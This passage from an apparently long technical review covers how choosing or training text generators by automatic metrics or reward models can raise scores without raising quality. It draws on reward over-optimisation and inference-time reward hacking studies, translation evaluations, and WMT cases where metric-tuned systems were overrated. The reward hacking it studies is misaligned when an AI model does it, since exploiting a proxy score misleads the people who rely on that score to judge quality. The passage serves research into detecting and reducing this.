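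### The simple case

Take all the candidates a generator could produce for one input, and measure quality and metric score in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Candidates with score s then have an average quality of r × s. The best score among n candidates averages m(n), the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Since the choice depends only on the score,

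average gain in quality = r × m(n)

The table uses r = 0.3.

| Candidates | Gain in score, m(n) | Gain in quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Quality keeps rising, but the score rises more than three times as fast. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value the most. The returns also diminish quickly. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation and adds 0.22 standard deviations of quality.

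Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove a version of this result for a score that equals quality plus independent normal error. The correlation is then

r = 1 / √(1 + error variance / quality variance)

and r is also the share of the possible gain that selection achieves. With r = 0.3, choosing by the metric gives 30% of the improvement that a perfect judge of quality would get from the same pool.

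A correlation of 0.3 is close to the 0.33 that Banerjee and Lavie found for METEOR on individual Chinese–English translations. They compared translations of different sentences, so the correlation within a pool could be lower. The gain is also only an average, and with r = 0.3 and 20 candidates, the chosen one is worse than the generator's average output about 28% of the time.

### Three ways for selection to do harm

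In the simple case, if the score correlates positively with quality, choosing the highest-scoring candidate improves quality a little on average, and choosing from a larger pool always improves it more. Selection lowers average quality only when these conditions don't hold.

**Rare, very large errors.** Suppose r is 0.3 as before, but one candidate in 100 triggers a fault that adds a huge random amount to its score, whatever its quality. Any pool with a faulty score will return a faulty candidate, which is on average no better than a random one. A pool of five contains a fault 5% of the time, and a pool of 500 more than 99% of the time. The average gain in quality over a random pick is 0.33 with five candidates, 0.46 with 20, 0.28 with 100 and 0.01 with 500, so choosing from the largest pool is almost no better than picking at random.

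Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that choosing ever higher scores brings average quality back to its level before selection when the score's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, so that extreme errors are far more common than extreme quality. This can happen even when the score and quality are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give an example in which the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, so the correlation is above 0.9999. The goal still falls back to its starting average as the chosen scores rise, because the errors follow a power law.

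BLEU cannot exceed 1, so its errors can't be extreme in this mathematical sense. In practice, a few errors much larger than the real differences between candidates are enough to cause the same problem.

**A relation that reverses at high scores.** Longer replies are often more informative, until they ramble. A score that keeps rewarding length will be accurate for most candidates but too high for the longest. Suppose candidates with score s have an average quality of 0.5s − 0.2(s² − 1), and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The overall correlation between score and quality is 0.5, which is higher than in the first example.

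| Candidates | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in quality | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.16 | −0.31 |

With 1,000 candidates, the chosen one is clearly worse than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar reversal with a recommendation algorithm whose developers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the developers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, and the setting ranked highest by the measure scored 986.

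A metric can correlate well with human ratings across a test set because both are higher for easy inputs than for hard ones, even if the correlation is negative among the candidates for each input. Suppose an easy sentence has two translations with BLEU scores of 0.60 and 0.70 and human ratings of 5 and 4, while a hard one has translations with BLEU scores of 0.20 and 0.30 and ratings of 2 and 1. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings is 0.84 over all four translations but −1 within each pair, so choosing by BLEU gives the worse translation both times. If the correlation within a pool is −0.3, the formula for the simple case applies with its sign reversed, and the highest-scoring of 20 candidates is 0.56 standard deviations worse than average.

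### A re-ranker adds its own errors

A trained re-ranker chooses by predicted metric scores, so there are two correlations to consider. Let a be the correlation between the prediction and the metric, and r the correlation between the metric and quality. If the prediction contains no information about quality beyond what the metric score already provides, the two multiply:

correlation of prediction with quality = a × r

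If a = 0.5 and r = 0.3, their product is 0.15. Choosing the best of 20 candidates then raises the metric by 0.93 standard deviations and quality by 0.28.

A re-ranker's correlation with quality isn't always the product of its correlation with the metric and the metric's correlation with quality. Suppose a metric score is quality plus noise from the accidental wording of the reference, and the score's correlation with quality is 0.3. A re-ranker that never sees the reference cannot predict that noise, so with enough training it might predict quality alone. Its correlation would then be 0.3 with the metric but 1 with quality. But if the only predictable part of the metric is how typical the phrasing is, the re-ranker may learn that and nothing about quality.

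The BLEU scores that Hu and colleagues reported allow a rough estimate of a. Choosing from 20 candidates, their re-ranker got about 23% of the possible gain over a random pick, which in the simple case means that a is about 0.23. (This mixes test and development data, and BLEU for a whole test set is not an average over replies.)

If r is 0.3 and the correlations multiply, the correlation with quality is 0.07. Choosing the best of five candidates, as BERT-R did, would then improve quality by 0.08 standard deviations. BERT-R's human evaluation was too small to detect such an effect reliably, so its ratings could have stayed flat without any of the three kinds of harm.

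### When averaging several metrics helps

Suppose each of k metrics equals quality plus an error, all on the same scale. Every error has variance s², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of the summed errors consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

error variance = s² × [c + (1 − c)/k]

The second term shrinks as k grows, but the first stays at c × s² because averaging doesn't remove errors that the metrics share. The table shows the effect of averaging metrics that each have a correlation of 0.3 with quality.

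| Metrics | Error variance, c = 0.2 | Correlation with quality | Error variance, c = 0.8 | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 0.30 | 1.00 s² | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.47 s² | 0.42 | 0.87 s² | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.33 s² | 0.48 | 0.83 s² | 0.33 |
| No limit | 0.20 s² | 0.58 | 0.80 s² | 0.33 |

Using three metrics raises the gain from choosing the best of 20 candidates from 0.56 to 0.78 standard deviations when c = 0.2, but only to 0.60 when c = 0.8.

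Metrics that compare the output with the same reference are probably closer to the second case. Under these assumptions, the correlation between two metrics is r² + (1 − r²)c, where r is each metric's correlation with quality and c is the correlation between their errors. Ravaut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between ROUGE-1 and BERTScore on summaries, and 0.66 between ROUGE-1 and BARTScore. If r were 0.3, c would be about 0.85 for the first pair and 0.63 for the second. Averaging BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore therefore cannot correct their shared bias against unusual wording.

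Including a much worse metric can also make the average less accurate. If two metrics have independent errors and equal weights, adding the second helps only when its error variance is less than three times that of the first. Whether people prefer outputs chosen by a combination of metrics has to be tested separately.

### The 2022 experiments on best-of-n selection

Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates is called best-of-n, and most research on it with large pools uses reward models, which learn from human preferences between responses. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and text metrics do the same job, since both score the quality of generated text. In a test built for reward models, he used CometKiwi, a small translation metric from 2022, to choose the better of two translations. It was right 86% of the time on difficult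 English–Chinese pairs, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though it was well behind on translations into English. A re-ranker trained to predict BLEU is more like a reward model than BLEU is, because it scores text with a neural network and without a reference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far selection can go before quality falls. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and called its scores the gold reward. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then selected responses with the small models and checked them with the large one.

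The gold reward first rose with n and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here R is the gain in gold reward, and log is the natural logarithm. The quantity under the square root is the KL divergence, which measures how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. α describes the initial gain from selection, and β describes the loss that eventually exceeds it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.70 at n = 5, peaks at 1.00 near n = 147, and falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000.

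Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses and then tested it successfully on pools of up to 60,000. Reward models with more parameters or more training data gave better results and less over-optimisation. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

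These experiments measure how far a small model departs from a large one. They leave out any errors the large model makes about what people want, so they may understate the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 responses per prompt, varying the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows in proportion to

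√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Selecting harder stops paying off once K exceeds roughly log M. The best gold reward in each experiment fitted a curve based on √log M closely, although for the smallest reward model a curve based on log M did about as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. More training data for a re-ranker should therefore help, but slowly.

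### Why quality eventually falls

Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors cannot explain the fall in quality, because quality would then keep rising indefinitely. They mainly blame extremal errors, which occur when selection finds responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Heavy-tailed errors could also explain the fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them. When the reward model Starling 7B scored 16,000 chatbot responses, the scores were roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the size of the error depends on quality.

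In one example, the scores of very good and very bad responses are exact, while those of middling responses contain large random errors that average zero. In a big enough pool, the top scores all belong to middling responses, because only their scores can be much too high.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a case with right and wrong answers. Correct responses have normally distributed scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and incorrect ones have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If μ₁ is higher but σ₂ is larger, selection helps in small pools, where the averages matter most, and fails in large ones, where the spread does. The best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at about

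n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

If good candidates' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad candidates' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. Reducing the larger standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000, so the safe pool size is very sensitive to how much bad candidates' scores vary. Text metrics could plausibly give bad candidates widely varying scores, because one wrong translation may share almost all its words with the reference and another almost none.

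Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, connect these cases with a formula that makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Let u be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average quality of candidates at that rank. The average quality of the best of n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ determines how much each rank counts. With n = 5, the top 1% of ranks has about 5% of the weight, and with n = 64 it has nearly half. A metric that does well on average can therefore still fail in a large pool, where the result depends almost entirely on the highest scores. A larger pool can reduce quality only if Q(u) falls over some range of u, meaning that candidates with higher scores there are worse.

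When quality has an upper limit and errors in the score are independent of it, the effect of adding candidates depends on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. With normal errors, the quality of the selected candidate approaches the best possible. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it plateaus. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to the average, and a higher correlation between score and quality only delays this. If the errors are normal but largest for the worst candidates, selection can do worse than picking at random. This happened in the team's simulations even with a rank accuracy of 0.83.

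*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a limit on best-of-n by constructing a reward model for which the method always picks the worst of a set of responses. Failures seem to be less common in practice. Gui and colleagues analysed public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all of them were in programming.

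Another experiment used pools of 256 answers to mathematics problems. The clearest failure came when a reward model called Tulu scored answers without being given the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and had fallen by 6 percentage points at 256. But accuracy did not fall significantly when the question was masked and the usual format was kept. The unfamiliar format may therefore have mattered more than the missing information.

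Most of the re-rankers in the previous sections chose among 5 to 60 candidates, and with so few, average accuracy still matters a good deal. Over-optimisation is a more serious concern for translation systems that choose among hundreds.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller pool. Gui and colleagues use half of a labelled dataset to check whether the top-ranked candidates are worse than average and, if so, to choose a limit on pool size. They then use the other half to test whether the limit helps. Their check predicted where a limit would help about as well as ordinary rank accuracy did, so its main advantage is that it also indicates which pool sizes are risky.

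Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores, takes the curve with the higher mean to represent the correct responses, and estimates n* from the two curves. The rule assumes that correct responses score higher on average, which is uncertain when BLEU is used to score conversations.

Khalaf and colleagues keep the pool of candidates but do not always choose the one with the highest score. In soft best-of-n, the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to exp(λ × score), so a λ of zero gives a random pick and a very large λ gives the top-scoring candidate. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the pool size at random, and HedgeTune, which sets λ or the pool size using examples whose true quality is known. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that the soft version can reduce over-optimisation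 when the reward model is weak. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) adjusts how strongly it favours high scores for each prompt, based on how many candidates score near the maximum.

Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error, which is larger for unusual responses, from the score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K problems.

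| Selection by | GSM8K, best pool size | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best pool size | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The same penalty could be less useful in a chatbot re-ranker trained to predict BLEU, because the re-ranker may already favour typical wording too much.

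## What human judges find when a metric picks the output

BERT-R's human evaluation was too small to show whether choosing replies by predicted metric scores made them better or worse. Translation researchers have tested metric-based selection more thoroughly, often with professional translators marking errors. Most of them used a metric or a quality estimate directly to choose translations instead of training a re-ranker to predict one, so their results don't reflect the errors a re-ranker makes when predicting scores.

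### Five utility metrics in 2021

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested MBR decoding with five utility metrics. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence and used each metric to choose one. Nine professional translators then marked errors using MQM, where lower scores are better.

| Output | BLEU, English–German | Log-probability, English–German | MQM, English–German | MQM, German–English |
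|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | −11.2 | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Only the two versions of BLEURT were significantly better than beam search, and only for translation into German. For German, BLEURT 0.2 cut the error score by 18%, while BLEU fell by almost 9 points. A developer who went by BLEU would have rejected the better translations. The biggest improvement was in words that did not suit the context, where major errors fell from 151 to 98.

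MBR with BLEU did slightly better than beam search, but its output was mostly similar. Measured against beam search's output, it has a BLEU of 77, compared with 40 for MBR with BLEURT 0.2. Freitag and colleagues explain that a metric based on overlap rewards the most common wording, which is most likely to match a reference. The log-probabilities are consistent with this explanation, and BERT-R's design should also lead it to favour common wording.

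The closest evidence here on how humans judge selection by BERTScore comes from YiSi, which also compares word vectors. The English–German translations it picked had a 20% higher error score than beam search's, the worst result of the five, but its German–English translations were slightly better than beam search's. The paper marks significance only for improvements, so it is unclear whether the poor English–German result is due to chance.

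The study also had two human references for each sentence, so the team could check the oracle by picking the sample with the best BLEURT score against one reference and scoring it against the other. These samples averaged 0.774. MBR's choices, made without a reference, averaged 0.789, so the pool of samples was a better guide to one person's translation than another person's translation was.

### When the pool or the metric is weaker

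The same team repeated the test with a smaller translation model, which had 93 million parameters instead of 375 million. Three professional translators rated the output from 0 to 6.

| Output, English–German | BLEURT 0.2 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, beam search | 71.6 | 4.47 |
| Large model, MBR with BLEURT | 79.0 | 4.67 |
| Small model, beam search | 69.7 | 4.31 |
| Small model, MBR with BLEURT | 70.5 | 3.55 |

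BLEURT rose for both models, but the small model's translations became much worse. MBR needs good samples both as candidates and as stand-ins for the reference.

Choosing by quality estimation (QE) did badly even with the large model. Returning the sample with the highest COMET-QE score from the same kind of pool lowered the human rating to 4.05 with the 2020 version and 3.44 with the 2021 version. Yet each version scored the translations it selected higher than any other output in the comparison. Some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source sentence.

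Freitag and colleagues suggest that QE lacks MBR's protection against strange samples. QE scores each sample alone, so a single badly overrated one among 1,000 can be chosen as the output. This looks like the case of rare, very large errors, where bigger pools do more harm.

### One quality estimate or several

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compares two re-rankers that both work without a reference. The fixed re-ranker returns the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score. The tuned re-ranker uses the weighted sum of four QE scores and the generator's log-probability:

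S(y) = w₁ × COMET-QE + w₂ × TransQuest + w₃ × MBART-QE + w₄ × OpenKiwi + w₅ × log-probability

Minimum error rate training sets the re-ranker's five weights to maximise COMET on a validation set, and COMET can influence the tuned re-ranker only through those weights. A translation that COMET-QE overrates must also do fairly well on the other scores to be chosen.

The researchers asked people to rate translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). The large models were trained on over 20 million sentence pairs and the small ones on about 200,000. An asterisk marks a rating significantly better than beam search's.

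| System | COMET, English–Russian | English–Russian, large | English–German, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.536 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Fixed re-ranker | 0.621 | 3.25 | 4.19 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned re-ranker | 0.644 | 3.65 | 4.33 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR with COMET | 0.624 | 3.66 | 4.27 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned re-ranker, then MBR | 0.674 | 3.72* | 4.30 | 3.83* | 4.09* |

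The fixed re-ranker raised COMET scores on all four test sets, but human judges rated its translations below beam search's on all four, though by only 0.01 points on one. On English–Russian, its COMET score was almost the same as MBR's, but judges rated its translations 0.41 points lower. COMET-QE, which chose the translations, is closely related to COMET, so COMET was a poor check on its choices.

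A second evaluation, limited to the large models, used a version of MQM in which higher scores are better.

| English–Russian | Major errors | Critical errors | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 239 | 49 | 79.78 |
| Fixed re-ranker | 254 | 80 | 76.25 |
| Tuned re-ranker | 141 | 45 | 85.97 |

The tuned re-ranker's improvement was significant, and about half of the baseline's wrong word choices disappeared. On English–German, it scored only slightly higher than beam search (96.20 against 95.66), while the fixed re-ranker again scored lowest (93.47).

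These results support combining several scores, but they don't show which ones mattered. Much of the benefit may have come from the generator's log-probability ruling out strange translations. A human evaluation of the tuned re-ranker without that term would have helped to test this.

The small models improved here, whereas the small model in the 2021 BLEURT experiment got worse. This may be because the 2021 team generated candidates by unrestricted sampling, while the small models in this study generated them by beam search. When the researchers in this study tried unrestricted sampling, their re-rankers usually scored well below the beam search baseline on the automatic metrics.

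### Selecting from a language model's translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested selection with a much stronger generator, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They sampled 128 translations of each source text and compared the selected ones with greedy decoding. The human evaluation covered 400 passages in each of six language pairs: Chinese into English, and English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili. For each passage, one rater marked MQM errors in every version, so differences between raters don't affect the comparison, but no second rater checked the judgements.

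Selecting by a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. Four combinations were significantly worse: MetricX for Chinese–English, MetricX-QE and IndicCOMET for English–Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE for English–Swahili. (IndicCOMET and AfriCOMET are versions of COMET for Indian and African languages.)

Several other neural metrics gave the opposite result. The table shows averages over all 14 language pairs in the automatic evaluation. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the rest.

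| Evaluation metric | Greedy decoding | MBR with MetricX | Selection by MetricX-QE | MBR with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.61 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 27.1 |

XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL were not used to choose the MetricX translations, yet both scored them well above greedy decoding. Checking the output with a different metric is therefore not enough if the two metrics make similar mistakes. COMET-22 and BLEU scores were lower, but the fall in BLEU is hard to interpret because BLEU also fell in 2021 when using BLEURT improved the translations. MBR with BLEU, which the human evaluation did not include, raised BLEU by 0.7 points and left the neural scores almost unchanged.

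### Averaging the ranks

The same study combined metrics by rank. Each metric orders the 128 samples from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the system returns the sample with the lowest average rank:

average rank(h) = [rank₁(h) + rank₂(h) + … + rank_K(h)] / K

Ranks avoid the hidden weights in BERT-R's sum, although closely related metrics still count several times.

The best combination used all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX and word-based metrics such as BLEU. Across the six language pairs, it was significantly better than greedy decoding (p < 0.001), and it was the best system in every pair except English–Hindi. The table breaks down the MQM scores for two of the pairs, where an asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding. (Mastodon is a social network.)

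| Text | Greedy | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 2.52 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| English–German, user reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.11 | 3.90 | 2.81 |
| English–German, Mastodon | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| English–German, speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 5.43* | 2.97 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English, news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.83 | 3.36 | 3.90 |
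| Chinese–English, user reviews | 2.28 | 2.93* | 2.83* | 2.45 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English, manuals | 1.70 | 2.60* | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.58 |

Averaging the ranks beat greedy decoding on five of the seven kinds of text, and MetricX on three. The combination was worse than greedy decoding on news in both pairs, although neither difference was significant.

Kovacs and colleagues attribute the improvement to metrics overrating different translations, so that their errors partly cancel when averaged. Individually, the metrics correlated weakly with human judgement. Across the six language pairs, the Kendall correlation with the human error scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 for BLEU and from 0.09 to 0.34 for XCOMET-XL, one of the best metrics. These figures cover only the translations that people rated, most of which a metric had already selected, so the correlation over all 128 samples could differ.

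### "Not yet" becomes "not in stock"

One Chinese passage in the study shows how a metric can pick a bad translation. The writer has phoned a seller to ask whether an order has shipped. The sentence to translate comes next and means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Greedy decoding produced "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon."

MBR with MetricX and MBR with XCOMET-XXL both selected a smoother sentence, in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet" but can ship it that afternoon. There is nothing about stock in the source. The table compares the two translations with the one that had the best average rank, the greedy version without the word "and".

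| | Greedy | MetricX and XCOMET-XXL | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM errors, fluency | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| MQM errors, accuracy | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| COMET-22 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET-22 gave the false translation clearly lower scores, so the combination did not select it. But the combination did not select the best translation either. The rater gave the selected translation one more error point than the one from greedy decoding, and found no errors in the translation with the highest CometKiwi23-XXL score.

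A possible cause is that MetricX compares a candidate with the other samples and ignores the source. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, the mistake improves a candidate's score. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the false translation also scored better in the table, where MetricX compared candidates with the human reference. Missing context may also have contributed. The rater could read the question about shipping, but the metrics scored one segment at a time, and "not yet" alone could mean several things.

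In the languages with the most training data, selecting outputs with a single metric generally reduced fluency errors but made accuracy worse in most language pairs. On Chinese–English user reviews, MBR with MetricX cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. There are exceptions, such as English–German news, where both kinds of error increased.

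### Why the results changed between 2021 and 2024

Kovacs and colleagues' main explanation is that the generators improved. Older systems made many fluency and style errors, which a neural metric can detect. Gemini made few, so there was less to gain from selecting outputs by metric, and the metric's own mistakes could outweigh the benefit. On Chinese–English news, accuracy errors accounted for 3.03 of greedy decoding's 3.56 error points, and selection by metric tended to make accuracy worse.

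The earlier studies partly support this. In 2021, beam search's German–English output already had fewer errors than the human translation, and no metric's selections were significantly better. In *Quality-Aware Decoding*, ratings improved significantly more often for the small models than for the large ones. But the 2021 experiment with the small model showed that a weaker generator does not always benefit more. Selection seems to help most when the pool contains good translations that the usual decoding method misses.

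Weak references are a less convincing explanation. Greedy decoding beat the human reference in all six language pairs, so some references were probably poor. Poor references could distort the scores of a metric that compares translations with them, but they cannot explain why the raters saw no improvement, because the selection methods used no human references. CometKiwi23-XXL doesn't use references either, and its scores for the selected translations were still too high.

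The metrics' shared errors explain why XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL showed gains that people did not see, but they do not by themselves explain why the human result changed. BLEURT was also trained on human ratings and presumably had its own faults in 2021, yet selecting translations with it still gave better ones than beam search.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the generator. The 2021 study used BLEURT, 1,000 unrestricted samples and a beam search baseline. The 2024 study used other metrics, 128 samples from a restricted method and a greedy baseline, and nobody rated translations chosen with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues estimated from correlations that BLEURT would have done no better than the metrics they tested, but they call this an imperfect simulation. Better generators are the most plausible cause of the different results. If so, selection by one metric should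 help even less with today's models.

### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT's general translation task offers a check on finished systems. The organisers first rank all entries with AutoRank, a combination of metrics that gives the best system a score of 1. They then have people rate a selection of them.

In 2024, WMT's automatic ranking, AutoRank, combined the metrics MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-DA-XL and placed Unbabel-Tower70B first in all 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human raters placed it in the top group of machine systems in eight. The exceptions were English into Chinese, Icelandic and Spanish, and for Spanish four other systems had higher average ratings. The organisers think AutoRank probably favoured Unbabel-Tower70B because the system used MBR decoding with COMET and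 AutoRank also included a COMET metric. It was one of the best systems that year, but its lead in AutoRank overstated its quality.

For 2025, the organisers widened AutoRank to five metrics, including two language models that graded translations from written instructions. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned before the human results came in that the ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking. They had included the grading method GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce this bias, but they added that some teams had trained their systems on it.

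The clearest case was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters. *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* describes how its developers first trained it on translations from several other systems, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined several scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) identifies two of the training signals as XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA grader running on the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank's metrics were related to these but not identical, because it used a smaller XCOMET model and ran GEMBA with different language models.

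Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. The table shows its rank among the machine systems by average human score. Small differences in rank are often not significant.

| Place in human evaluation | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| 1st | English–Korean |
| 2nd | English–Chinese, English–Czech, English–Russian |
| 3rd | Czech–Ukrainian, English–Serbian |
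| 4th | English–Icelandic, English–Italian, English–Ukrainian, Japanese–Chinese |
| 5th | Czech–German, English–Estonian, English–Maasai |
| 7th | English–Japanese |
| Joint 12th | English–Egyptian Arabic |
| 18th (last) | English–Bhojpuri |

The system's median place was fourth, which is impressive for a model competing with much larger ones. A translation researcher's separate check of 40 Serbian documents also put it near the top. The human results show that AutoRank overrated the system, but not that tuning on metrics made its translations worse. To find that out, people would have to rate the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

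Egyptian Arabic shows how far apart the scores can be. The human scores below run from 0 to 100, as do GPT-4.1's grades.

| System | Human score | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 0.265 | 84.1 |
| Command A | 74.0 | 0.238 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 0.388 | 75.0 |

The organisers report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which is probably what happened here. Metrics that do not receive the name of the target language can easily miss this. GPT-4.1 received it and ranked the four systems more sensibly, but still gave a score of 75 to translations that people considered almost worthless. Tuning on metrics may not have caused the mistake, since several general-purpose systems scored just as badly. But training with a reward that cannot detect the wrong dialect would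 not discourage its use.

AutoRank also affects which systems people evaluate. In 2025 the organisers could afford human ratings for about 18 of the roughly 30 to 45 systems per language pair, and they used AutoRank to choose them. For the rest, the automatic rank became the official result. A system with inflated metric scores can therefore displace a better one from the human evaluation, and the better system's official rank then depends on the same metrics.

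## Training the text generator itself on a metric

Developers can also train the generator on metric scores, so that its first output scores well and the system needs no candidate pool or re-ranker. This is riskier than re-ranking, which can only choose among outputs that the generator already produces. Choosing from a pool of n makes any particular output at most n times as likely, so an output that turns up once in a billion samples stays very rare with a pool of 100.

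A re-ranker can only choose from the outputs the generator gives it, whereas training on a metric changes the generator itself. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more probable, and the next outputs come from the updated generator. After many small updates, the generator can produce outputs that no pool from the original generator would have contained, including some that the metric badly overrates.

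### Minimum risk training and reinforcement learning

Minimum risk training adjusts the generator to reduce its expected loss over the training data:

Risk(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₕ P(h | x; θ) × Δ(h, y)

Here x is an input, y is its reference, h is a possible output, and θ stands for the generator's parameters. Δ is a loss such as 1 − BLEU. MBR decoding also minimises expected loss, but it does so by choosing an output, without changing the generator.

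There are too many possible outputs to sum over, so in practice the inner sum covers a small set of candidates. Suppose there are three candidates, with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 and an average score of 0.40.

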